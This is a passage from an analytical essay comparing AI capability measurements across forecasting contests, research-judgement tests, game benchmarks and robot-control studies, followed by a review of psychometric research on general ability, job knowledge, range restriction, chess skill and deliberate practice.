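Horizons at 80 percent success are also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing file or a vague request. The model with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours has an 80 percent horizon of two hours. If 15 percent of tasks of every length are impossible, the model must complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Its 80 percent horizon then drops from two hours to 24 minutes, while its 50 percent horizon drops only from 10 hours to 6.6. If 20 percent are impossible, it has no 80 percent horizon.

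OpenAI's results look somewhat like this. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore probably two or three hours, more than ten times the length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time. Naam's comparison is good evidence that AI is unreliable at real work, but the factors of 33 and 41 exaggerate how much shorter the tasks are that it can do.

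Success also varied by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Both are technical jobs at an AI company, so there is no single time horizon even within AI research.

Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The result shows that these models fall short at this work, but because all six failed, it doesn't show whether the more generally capable ones came closer.

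### Games and opponents

None of these tasks includes an opponent who adapts. Negotiations, strategy games and simulated markets do, but they make models harder to rank on a single scale. The usual rating systems give each player one number *R* and set A's chance of beating B at σ(*R*ᴬ − *R*ᴮ), much as the ECI gives each model one capability. Such ratings cannot fit a case in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Results may also depend on the opponent's style, as when a stubborn negotiator does well against an accommodating one but reaches no deal with another stubborn one. In such cases, adding or removing entrants can change the ranking even though no model has changed.

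A simulated business that a model runs alone avoids this problem, but scoring it by the final bank balance can exaggerate small differences between models. A model that earns 3 percent a week ends the year with 66 percent more money than one that earns 2 percent.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that tests a simpler part of the skill, working out how a game functions and then acting efficiently. People can solve all of the games, but R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1 percent at release. Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 were near zero. All of these models did well on general benchmarks, so a high general score did not yet bring success at the games.

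GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, using OpenAI software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. It took fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels it completed. The ARC Prize Foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people even once they could solve the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as people do.

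A skill can stay near zero while general scores rise, and then improve suddenly. Every model failed ARC-AGI-3 at first, so a correlation between it and the ECI at launch would have revealed little about whether the games needed a separate ability. Astra's result does not show that it would do well against an opponent trying to mislead it.

### Forecasting contests

Planning also depends on predicting what will happen. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

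100 × ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and *q* is the professionals' probability. If the professionals gave it 60 percent, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it 49 percent. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average scores:

| Contest | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
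| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in the summer was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). That *p*-value implies a margin of error of about six points, so either team could really be a few points better. But the improvement since 2025 is much too large to be chance.

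General capability rose throughout these two years, but the bots showed no gain on the professionals in the first four contests. The margins of error were about nine to eleven points, which could hide some improvement. Even so, someone who expected forecasting skill to rise steadily with benchmark scores would have overestimated the bots in mid-2025 and probably underestimated them a year later.

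In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten. Performance evidently depends on developers' choices of model and software as well as on access to a good model.

AI is also near parity in other contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. But some ForecastBench questions come with a market price, and on those questions, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw and none demonstrably beat it. A program could match the best people on those questions by copying the price, so parity there is weaker evidence of independent skill than the Metaculus result.

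de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August he thought they were close. He works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but the standings support him: bots then held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup, which is open to people and machines.

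### Judging research proposals

A forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, but nobody can quickly check whether a research idea was worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore used the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals in response to research questions, and the researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were strongly confident.

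Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68 percent for confident judgements, and an estimated 77 percent for the final 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference in 60 percent of pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both are among the best on general tests of agent work.

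The test is too small to establish that research judgement does not rise with general capability. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. If 15 models all guessed at random, the best would score about 59 percent on average, almost the same as Fable 5's score. Researchers would need about 190 pairs for an 80 percent chance of showing that a model with a true accuracy of 60 percent beats guessing. They might need about 1,500 to distinguish a 60 percent model from a 65 percent one.

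The test is large enough to support a weaker conclusion, that models that scored near chance, such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are very unlikely to have reached the researchers' level on this test, however well they do elsewhere. A model with a true accuracy of 65 percent would score 50 percent or less only about once in 500 tries, or somewhat more often in practice because the pairs share proposals.

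Fable 5's errors suggest that poor judgement is only part of the problem. It was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, clearly better than guessing. That leaves only about 4 correct out of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, and a score that low would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A model that did this consistently could tell the proposals apart and still pick the wrong one. Clearer instructions about what researchers value might then raise its score without making it more capable.

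Agreement with researchers is also an uncertain standard, because a model can agree with them without picking research that succeeds. *TastyBench* instead uses an outcome, testing whether models can predict which of two published papers will gain citations faster. Leading models did badly. But citations also depend on fame and fashion, and the test's creators suspect that citation rates are a flawed measure of good research.

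People still make most of these choices at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that its AI could do the work of a research intern, including well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Long Yue (2026) adds on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that decisions about what to do and whether to continue made up only a small share of the agents' output. This evidence shows what researchers delegate, which may be less than what the models could do.

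### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose results are easy to check, and on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, since a program can quickly reward a correct proof but not a good choice of research direction.

METR's November update supports the idea of a gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and said the results did not surprise him, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

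Whether the gap is *growing* is harder to establish, because these tests are new and show models at only one time. A gap in scores can also widen when both skills depend on the same ability. In the ECI's formula, suppose a verifiable test has a difficulty of 0, an open-ended test has a difficulty of 4, and both have a slope of 1:

| Capability | Verifiable test | Open-ended test | Gap in points |
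|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 48 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 76 |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 26 |

The gap between the two scores first widens and then closes, even though one ability drives both. An evaluator who saw only the first two rows might conclude that open-ended work needs something general progress does not supply. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose about as abruptly, though its games are verifiable.

Ease of checking does not explain all the unevenness either. Engineers can usually test inference code by running it, yet OpenAI's agents failed at most of the complex inference tasks. The bots have almost caught up at forecasting, which takes a good deal of judgement. This success fits the reinforcement learning explanation better than it first appears to, because forecasting questions have definite answers and developers can train models on thousands of past ones.

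Naam offers the most direct evidence of a widening gap. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. This comparison follows real work over time, which TASTE and METR's new tasks do not yet do. But OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If the tasks kept getting harder but not longer, the measured horizon could grow slowly even while the agents improved quickly. Researchers could test for this by giving successive models the same open-ended tasks and having experts grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

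## Physical tasks

Physical work takes planning, but a robot that has correctly decided to plug in a charger can still miss the socket. The usual test batteries contain no physical tasks, so they cannot show whether a better language model makes a better robot. To find out, researchers have to change the robot's language model and measure what the robot does.

### Two common designs

In one design, a language model processes camera images and selects the robot's next action, and separate software moves the robot. That software may be a trained controller, such as one that keeps a four-legged robot walking, or a program that calculates the joint angles needed to put the gripper where the model specifies. Developers can replace the language model without collecting new robot data.

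The other design is a vision-language-action model, which outputs movements itself. Developers start with a model that has learned from images and text, called the backbone. They attach a component that produces movements and train it on demonstrations, usually recordings of people steering a robot. A well-known example is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. Researchers can keep the demonstrations fixed and change only the backbone.

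### Replacing the planner

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the same control software and tested them on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 0.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra 22.5 percent. Astra beat all 40 trained robot policies (programs that choose a robot's movements) on the public leaderboard, where the best policy averaged 19.3 percent. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because the researchers gave it a description of each task and its scoring stages, which the policies did not have.

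*Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (Yuan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested several generations of models on the same tasks with a better harness. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 percent of the time and Astra 47 percent. Every Qwen model tested from before version 3.8 scored zero, including one with 122 billion parameters, while Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion, reached 8 percent. Most of these models had only one or two attempts at each task, but the zeros are consistent.

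General skills explain part of the pattern. To find an object, these models often write code that converts camera positions into robot positions. Earlier Qwen models made errors in 47 to 82 percent of these conversions, while GPT-5.6 Sol made errors in 0.7 percent. A robot that reaches for the wrong place fails even if it does everything else well. Success rates can therefore stay at zero for several generations of models and then rise quickly, as they did on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

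The improvement also appears on a real robot. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine models control one two-armed robot on six tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen, with 20 trials per task and at most 40 actions per trial. The newest Opus, Sol and Flash models all did much better than their predecessors. In the bowl-stacking task, the five stronger models succeeded in at least 70 percent of trials and the four weaker ones in at most 25 percent. This is some of the clearest evidence that newer versions of a model are better at a skill that bears on power, although nobody outside the companies knows whether they added robot data to the newer models' training.

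The best average score was 48 percent. Most of that came from partial progress, since models rarely finished the harder tasks. Leet and colleagues estimate that the record score doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026. That rate cannot last, because a score of 48 percent can double only once before reaching the maximum. GPT-6 Astra graded all the trials from video, including its own.

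A better general model is not always better at supervising a robot-control model. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. When the models chose the arm's movements themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of the tasks. They did far better when a vision-language-action (VLA) model proposed each movement and they could accept or change it, but all of them still did worse than the VLA model alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model at direct control, did worse as a supervisor than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode good proposals too often. But it was the only one to complete a significant share of three new tasks that the VLA model could not do alone.

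### What the control software adds

Changing the software around a model, called a harness, can matter as much as changing the model. Yuan and colleagues' harness doubled Astra's success rate on RoboDojo and raised that of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from 0.8 to 25 percent. Astra improved even more on the precision tasks, from 4 percent with the earlier harness to 21 percent, while the best trained policy scored 20 percent. Much of Astra's apparent weakness at precision therefore came from the earlier software.

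In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two language models write tools that carry out a whole movement, such as picking up an object and putting it down. Four models, including the two that wrote the tools, then used them on five RoboDojo tasks. Overall, they succeeded in 53 percent of attempts, compared with 18 percent when they directed the robot's fingertips step by step. A person using the same tools succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts, or 92 percent, while the best model managed 60 percent. The tools therefore allowed much better results than the models achieved, and the models lost many attempts through poor choices, such as gripping a shirt at the very tip of the sleeve.

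Some of this help still comes from human engineers. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to write robot-control programs. Newer models did better, but the models succeeded less often when the researchers replaced ready-made commands with the basic ones they are built from. Experts' programs using the basic commands succeeded 88.5 percent of the time. No model matched that on its first try, partly because the experts could test and correct their programs beforehand.

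### Replacing the backbone

Results for vision-language-action models are less consistent. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained nine backbones on the same robot data and tested them in three simulators. Backbones that were better at answering questions about images did better in Calvin, but not in Simpler or Libero. KosMos-2, the smallest backbone, came last in Calvin and first in Simpler.

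Backbones that score well on one of the three simulators do not consistently score well on the others. Across the nine backbones, the published scores correlate at −0.67 between Calvin and Simpler, −0.20 between Calvin and Libero, and 0.17 between Simpler and Libero, so they do not form a positive manifold, in which all the correlations would be positive. With nine models the correlations are imprecise, and each Simpler score comes from only 96 trials, which gives a margin of error of about eight points when the best and worst backbones differ by 16. Most of the backbones were also small, so range restriction may hide a real link.

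Comparing a much wider range of model sizes does reveal an effect of size. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared backbones with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, keeping the demonstrations and the design of the movement-producing component the same. They trained the policies on LIBERO and tested them on both LIBERO and LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects and surroundings.

| Backbone | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO |
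|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 90.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 91.2% | 29.3% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8 billion | 93.7% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 93.6% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 96.1% | 45.1% |

All the policies did well in familiar settings. In changed settings, the policy with the largest backbone, DeepSeek's model, was clearly ahead, but the one with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did no better than those with small backbones. DeepSeek's model also differs from the others in design and training, so size may not be the reason for its lead.

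On a real robot, the policy with the largest backbone plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 trials, while one with a 2-billion-parameter backbone did so in 4 of 10. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. Both could reach and grasp the plug, but the policy with the larger backbone was better at lining it up and pushing it in. This is surprising if large models mainly help by understanding instructions.

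Other comparisons favour training suited to robots. When *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared three backbones on real robots, only the older PaliGemma2 ever folded a shirt. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes extra training that adapts a backbone to robot work. With everything else held fixed, this training raised results by 7.6 to 21.4 points, about as much as the largest backbone gained on LIBERO-PRO.

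### Spatial questions answered in text

Developers often measure a model's understanding of physical scenes with written questions about pictures, such as which way a gripper should move. Yuan and colleagues found that six models' RoboDojo scores correlated positively with their scores on four general benchmarks: ERQA (questions about robot scenes), MMMU-Pro (college-level questions with images), ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a computer screen) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The correlations were strongest for ERQA and MMMU-Pro. But with only six models, even a correlation of 0.8 could be chance, and newer models tend to be better at all of these tasks.

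*VLM4VLA* tested whether the skill behind such answers helps a robot by training backbones on pointing, judging distances and answering questions about robot videos. One backbone improved by about 20 percent at pointing and another by about 15 percent on a spatial test. In Calvin, none of the retrained backbones produced a better robot policy than the original, and most produced a slightly worse one.

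The researchers traced the problem to the part of the backbone that processes images. Keeping this part fixed during robot training cut one model's success in Simpler from 47 to 26 percent. When they first trained a backbone to predict real robot movements, a policy whose vision part stayed fixed during robot training improved from 28 to 46 percent, but only if the earlier training had changed the vision part too. The features that help a model describe a cup apparently differ somewhat from those that help a robot grasp it. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *From Intention to Execution* that training on robot movements can also erode a backbone's general reasoning.

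### New places, objects and bodies

General models have their largest advantage in unfamiliar settings. Ge and colleagues calculate from the RoboDojo leaderboard that trained policies typically keep 12 to 16 percent of their success when the objects are rearranged at random, while Astra keeps 87 percent. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 tabletop tasks on a real two-armed robot. They gave π0.5 ten hours of demonstrations for each training task and gave the language models none. Each category is scored out of 20 points.

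| Category | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial understanding | 17.0 | 9.0 | 11.25 |
| New objects | 17.5 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Following instructions | 18.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| New combinations of skills | 20.0 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| Unseen tasks | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Qwen did worse than π0.5 in the first three categories but twice as well in the last two. The language models also had depth cameras, which π0.5 lacked. Even Astra earned less than half the points on unseen tasks.

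Robot data can improve performance in new places too, if the data are varied. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a study by Lin and colleagues, who collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 real-world tests. Success in new settings rose with the number of places and objects in the training data, but extra demonstrations in the same place stopped helping after about 50. Data from 32 places, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each, gave about 90 percent success with new objects in new places. According to *Physical AI* (2026), four people could collect enough data for two tasks in one afternoon.

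The same trend appears in homes. Developers trained versions of π0.5 on the same amount of data, drawn from between 3 and 104 locations. Performance in unseen homes generally improved with more locations, and with 104 it approached that of a model trained in the test homes. *Physical AI* also cites a review of 327 papers in which robot performance generally improved as a power law with data, model size and computing power, meaning that each doubling of the data, for example, cuts errors by the same proportion. But the survey finds no dependable link yet between a model's error in training and a robot's success at its task.

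General models have more trouble controlling robot bodies that are new to them. *OXE-AugE* (2025) reviews studies in which training on several types of robot transfers better than training on one, but the body still limits what a general model can do. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three leading models completed none of 25 simulated test tasks. On 25 easier tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 32 percent of the time, and success was less common on robots with more joints to control. In Berman and colleagues' tests, no model that controlled a simulated humanoid's joints got it to stand up from the floor.

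### Driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, shows how well a system engineered for one field can perform. It developed its cars over many years with their own sensors, detailed maps and large amounts of driving data. In the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). No general-purpose language model has a similar record at any physical job.

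Waymo's failures in 2026 mostly involved unusual situations. Its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November, after further incidents, California barred the cars from its freeways and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company then recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed lanes or failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

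Waymo says nobody was hurt in the construction closure that led to the ban, and cars with a low crash rate can still make rare, strange mistakes. The case supports both sides of the argument about robots. Driving data gave the cars a skill that general models lack, but their remaining errors look like failures of common sense, which general models might help to correct. Waymo has also drawn on Google's language-model research, so its cars are not purely a product of specialised engineering.

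### General models or physical data

Leet and colleagues suggest that general models may come to rival specialised robot systems. Results since July 2026 make this plausible for slow tabletop work, where most of the difficulty is in deciding where to reach and noticing when a grasp has failed. On such tasks, better language models have already improved robots' performance without anyone collecting new demonstrations.

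Physical data and specialised controllers matter more when movements must be fast. Berman and colleagues calculate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, but the language models they tested could give only one every few seconds. Slowness is also a practical problem in tasks that don't require fast movements. Yuan and colleagues allowed up to three hours for each simulated attempt, and attempts with Astra cost about $21 on average. Large backbones can still run quickly. Yu and colleagues' largest policy produced each short series of movements in about a fifth of a second, but it had to learn those movements from demonstrations.

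The two views may also converge, because general models can produce robot data. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, a leading model wrote programs that completed two gift-box tasks in simulation, and the researchers used recordings of those runs to train π0.5. This is a small example of what Bostrom called indirect reach, in which a system uses its strength in one skill to build another. If the method works widely, the supply of robot data will depend partly on general capability. But simulators reproduce friction and soft materials imperfectly, so the data may help least with tasks such as handling cloth or pushing a tight part into place.

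## Human experts: general intelligence against experience in a field

The choice between general models and robot data resembles the older question of whether a bright newcomer or an experienced worker does a job better. Psychologists have studied this question since Spearman's time because employers, armies and schools wanted to know whom to pick. Their answers vary with the people they study and with how they measure experience and performance.

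### Predicting performance at work

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, reviewed 85 years of research on hiring. They compared 19 selection methods by their *validity*, the correlation between a person's result and how well that person does the job, usually as rated by a supervisor. The figures came from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, went back over these meta-analyses, added newer ones and arrived at lower values:

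| Predictor | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Tests of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work samples (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The 0.51 for mental ability applies to jobs of medium complexity. In Schmidt and Hunter's review, the figure ranged from 0.23 for unskilled jobs to 0.58 for professional and managerial ones.

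In both columns, years of experience predict performance poorly, but job knowledge predicts it fairly well. Time spent in a job is evidently a bad measure of what someone has learned from it.

Job knowledge is not independent of ability, since able people learn a job faster. Scores on the two kinds of test correlate at 0.48. When both are used to predict performance, the 1998 figures give ability a weight of 0.36 and job knowledge a weight of 0.31. With the revised validities, the weights are 0.15 and 0.33. So the two columns disagree about whether general ability or knowledge of the field is the better guide to a worker's performance, once the other is known. (The weights leave out what ability contributes indirectly, by helping people acquire the knowledge.)

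### The formula for range restriction

The two estimates for mental ability differ mainly because of range restriction. Researchers can usually measure job performance only in people who have the job, and those people may differ less in ability than the people who might have applied. If *r* is the correlation in the full group and *u* is the spread of ability among the workers as a share of the spread in the full group, the correlation among the workers is

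r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

Suppose ability and performance correlate at 0.5 in the full group, and the standard deviation of ability among the workers is 40 percent of the full group's. The correlation among the workers is then 0.2/√0.79, or about 0.225. An extra point of ability improves performance as much as before, but the workers differ less in ability, so other influences account for a larger share of their differences in performance. The formula assumes that performance rises linearly with ability and that those other influences vary equally at every level of ability.

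Researchers can run the formula backwards to estimate *r* from *r′* if they know *u*. The 0.51 comes from John Hunter's analysis of studies by the US Department of Labor, in which the average correlation was 0.28. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and correcting for that raised the figure to 0.36. Hunter then estimated that workers in a typical job had 67 percent of the normal spread in ability, and correcting for that raised it to 0.51.

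### The dispute over the correction

Sackett and colleagues accept the first correction but reject the second, for range restriction. About 80 percent of the studies tested people who already had the job and had been hired without the test. Selection by other methods narrows the spread of ability much less. If an employer hires the top 30 percent of applicants by a method that correlates at 0.5 with ability, the new workers still have about 90 percent of the applicants' spread. For the spread to fall to 67 percent, the employer would have to hire only the top 5 percent, by a method that correlates at 0.8. In 264 later studies of the same test, the workers had 94 percent of the normal spread. Even with the most restriction Sackett and colleagues consider plausible, their estimate of 0.31 would rise only to 0.34.

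Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that Hunter did not have to guess, because the test's manual lists the spread for each group of workers and he compared those figures with the spread in the whole workforce. Hiring narrows a group, but so do other things, because people choose jobs that suit them and the worst and best workers tend to leave through dismissal or promotion. Applicants for a particular job have, on average, about 10 percent less spread than the whole workforce. Allowing for this would lower Hunter's figure to about 0.46, still well above 0.31. A newer method by Hunter, Schmidt and Le would raise it above 0.6.

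The two sides are partly answering different questions. An employer choosing between applicants needs the correlation between general intelligence and job performance among applicants, while someone asking how much general intelligence matters for doing a job needs the correlation among everyone who might have tried it. The estimate by Sackett and colleagues is probably too low for the second purpose, because it makes almost no allowance for how people sort themselves into jobs.

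A second dispute is over how well supervisors' ratings measure job performance. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) argue that the ratings are a poor measure. In data that Hunter had collected separately, mental ability correlated at 0.49 with hands-on tests of job tasks but at only 0.27 with ratings, without correction for range restriction. In US Army research, it correlated at 0.65 with a score for general soldiering and at 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers. But the soldiering score included written tests of job knowledge, which resemble an ability test more than most soldiering does. Supervisors may also notice things that a hands-on test doesn't measure, such as whether someone helps colleagues.

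Recent data give even lower correlations. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and reports a correlation of 0.22. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, also found a steep fall over time. At the extremes, ability explained 42.3 percent of the variance in performance in old data and 2.6 percent in recent data, equivalent to correlations of 0.65 and 0.16. They attribute the fall to education. Many employers now require a degree, so the applicants for any one job have become more alike in ability before the employer tests anyone. If they are right, ability still matters at work, but more of the selection for it now happens at university. Several of the critics have continued the argument with *In defence of cognitive ability testing*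 (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

### Differences within the top 1 percent

Range restriction is most severe among the very able. People in the top 1 percent of a bell curve have only 31 percent of the whole population's spread, so a correlation of 0.5 in the population falls to 0.18 among them. This smaller correlation can be mistaken for evidence that extra ability makes no difference beyond some threshold.

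The best-known evidence against such a threshold is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971. It gave the SAT to gifted children before they turned 13 and followed them for decades. Even within the top 1 percent, those with the highest scores later earned more doctorates and patents, and published more scientific work, than those who had barely qualified.

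That result is compatible with a correlation as low as 0.18. Suppose ability and achievement correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, and only one person in 740 reaches a particular achievement. About 2 percent of people in the bottom quarter of the top 1 percent in ability would reach it, compared with about 5 percent in the top quarter. Ability would be far from enough, but the ablest would still be more than twice as likely to succeed. Some of the real difference may also come from better schools and mentors, which the highest scorers might have found more easily.

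### Chess players

Chess avoids the problem of supervisors' ratings because players' Elo ratings are calculated from game results. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with about 1,800 participants. Chess skill correlated about equally with four broad abilities: 0.24 with reasoning about new problems, 0.22 with verbal knowledge and comprehension, 0.25 with short-term memory and 0.24 with mental speed. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in chess skill. When the researchers grouped the tests by content, numerical ability had the highest correlation (0.35) and visuospatial ability the lowest (0.13).

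Reasoning correlated less strongly with chess skill among better players, at 0.14 in samples of ranked players and 0.32 in samples of unranked ones. The correlation was also weaker among adults (0.11) than among young players (0.32). Many of the unranked players were probably young, so age and skill are hard to separate.

The psychologist Anders Ericsson (2016) attributed this pattern to mental skills that experts acquire in their field, such as ways of holding a whole position in memory. He wrote that these skills replace the general abilities that beginners rely on. If so, the correlation with general ability should disappear among experts.

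Range restriction could produce the same drop without any change in how players think. The formula also works for a group selected on skill instead of ability. Taking the best tenth of all players would leave 41 percent of the spread in skill, and a correlation of 0.32 would fall to 0.14, the figure Burgoyne and colleagues found in ranked players. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking how much average reasoning scores rise with each extra 100 rating points. Among strong players, the rise should be as large as among weak ones if range restriction explains the whole drop, and close to zero if Ericsson was right. In the interview *Intelligent People Tend To Be More Skilled in Chess*, the chess researchers said that some link between intelligence and skill remained among skilled players, but that nobody had yet established whether it holds at the very top.

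### How much practice explains

Ericsson is best known for the view that *deliberate practice*, meaning practice designed to improve performance, explains most of the difference between experts and everyone else. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 157 results from more than 11,000 people. *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (Macnamara, 2016) repeats the results as first published. The last column converts these results into correlations.

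| Field | Variance explained by practice | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 0.51 |
| Music | 21% | 0.46 |
| Sports | 18% | 0.42 |
| Education | 4% | 0.20 |
| Professions | under 1% | under 0.10 |

Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014) reports that practice explained about 12 percent of the variation in performance across all fields. In games, practice still looks like a better predictor than intelligence, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.24 for intelligence in chess. But the two correlations come from different samples. Players who win early may also practise more because they win, in which case some of the 0.51 reflects talent. The very low figure for professions is consistent with the 0.07 for years of experience. Professional work has no agreed form of practice and no standard measure of skill like the Elo rating, so poor measurement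 may partly explain why both figures are low.

Ericsson's main reply was that the meta-analysis had measured the wrong thing. He did his original research at music academies, where a master teacher instructs each student individually and sets goals and methods for practice between lessons. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, insist on defining deliberate practice this way, which excludes much of what Macnamara and her colleagues had counted. The objection is fair, since playing through favourite pieces is different from working to correct faults. But Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated Ericsson's best-known study, on violinists, and found that practice designed by a teacher explained no more of the variance in performance than practice in general.

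The stronger claim also fails after allowing for measurement error. People estimate their past practice from memory, and their errors weaken any correlation with performance. When Hambrick and others allowed for this in chess and music, practice still explained only about a third of the variance in performance. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, question whether the theory can still be tested.

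Among elite athletes, practice explained only about 1 percent of the variance in performance. Range restriction must be part of the reason, because nearly everyone at that level has trained for thousands of hours. Practice can therefore be essential for reaching the Olympics even if it barely helps predict who wins there. Similarly, ability can be essential for entering a profession that selects for it, even if it barely helps predict who performs best within that profession.

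### How world-class performers develop

Most of this research used students, club players and young athletes, but *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed evidence on the very best adults. According to Silicon Canals, its 19 datasets covered 34,839 top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic athletes, leading chess players and classical composers.

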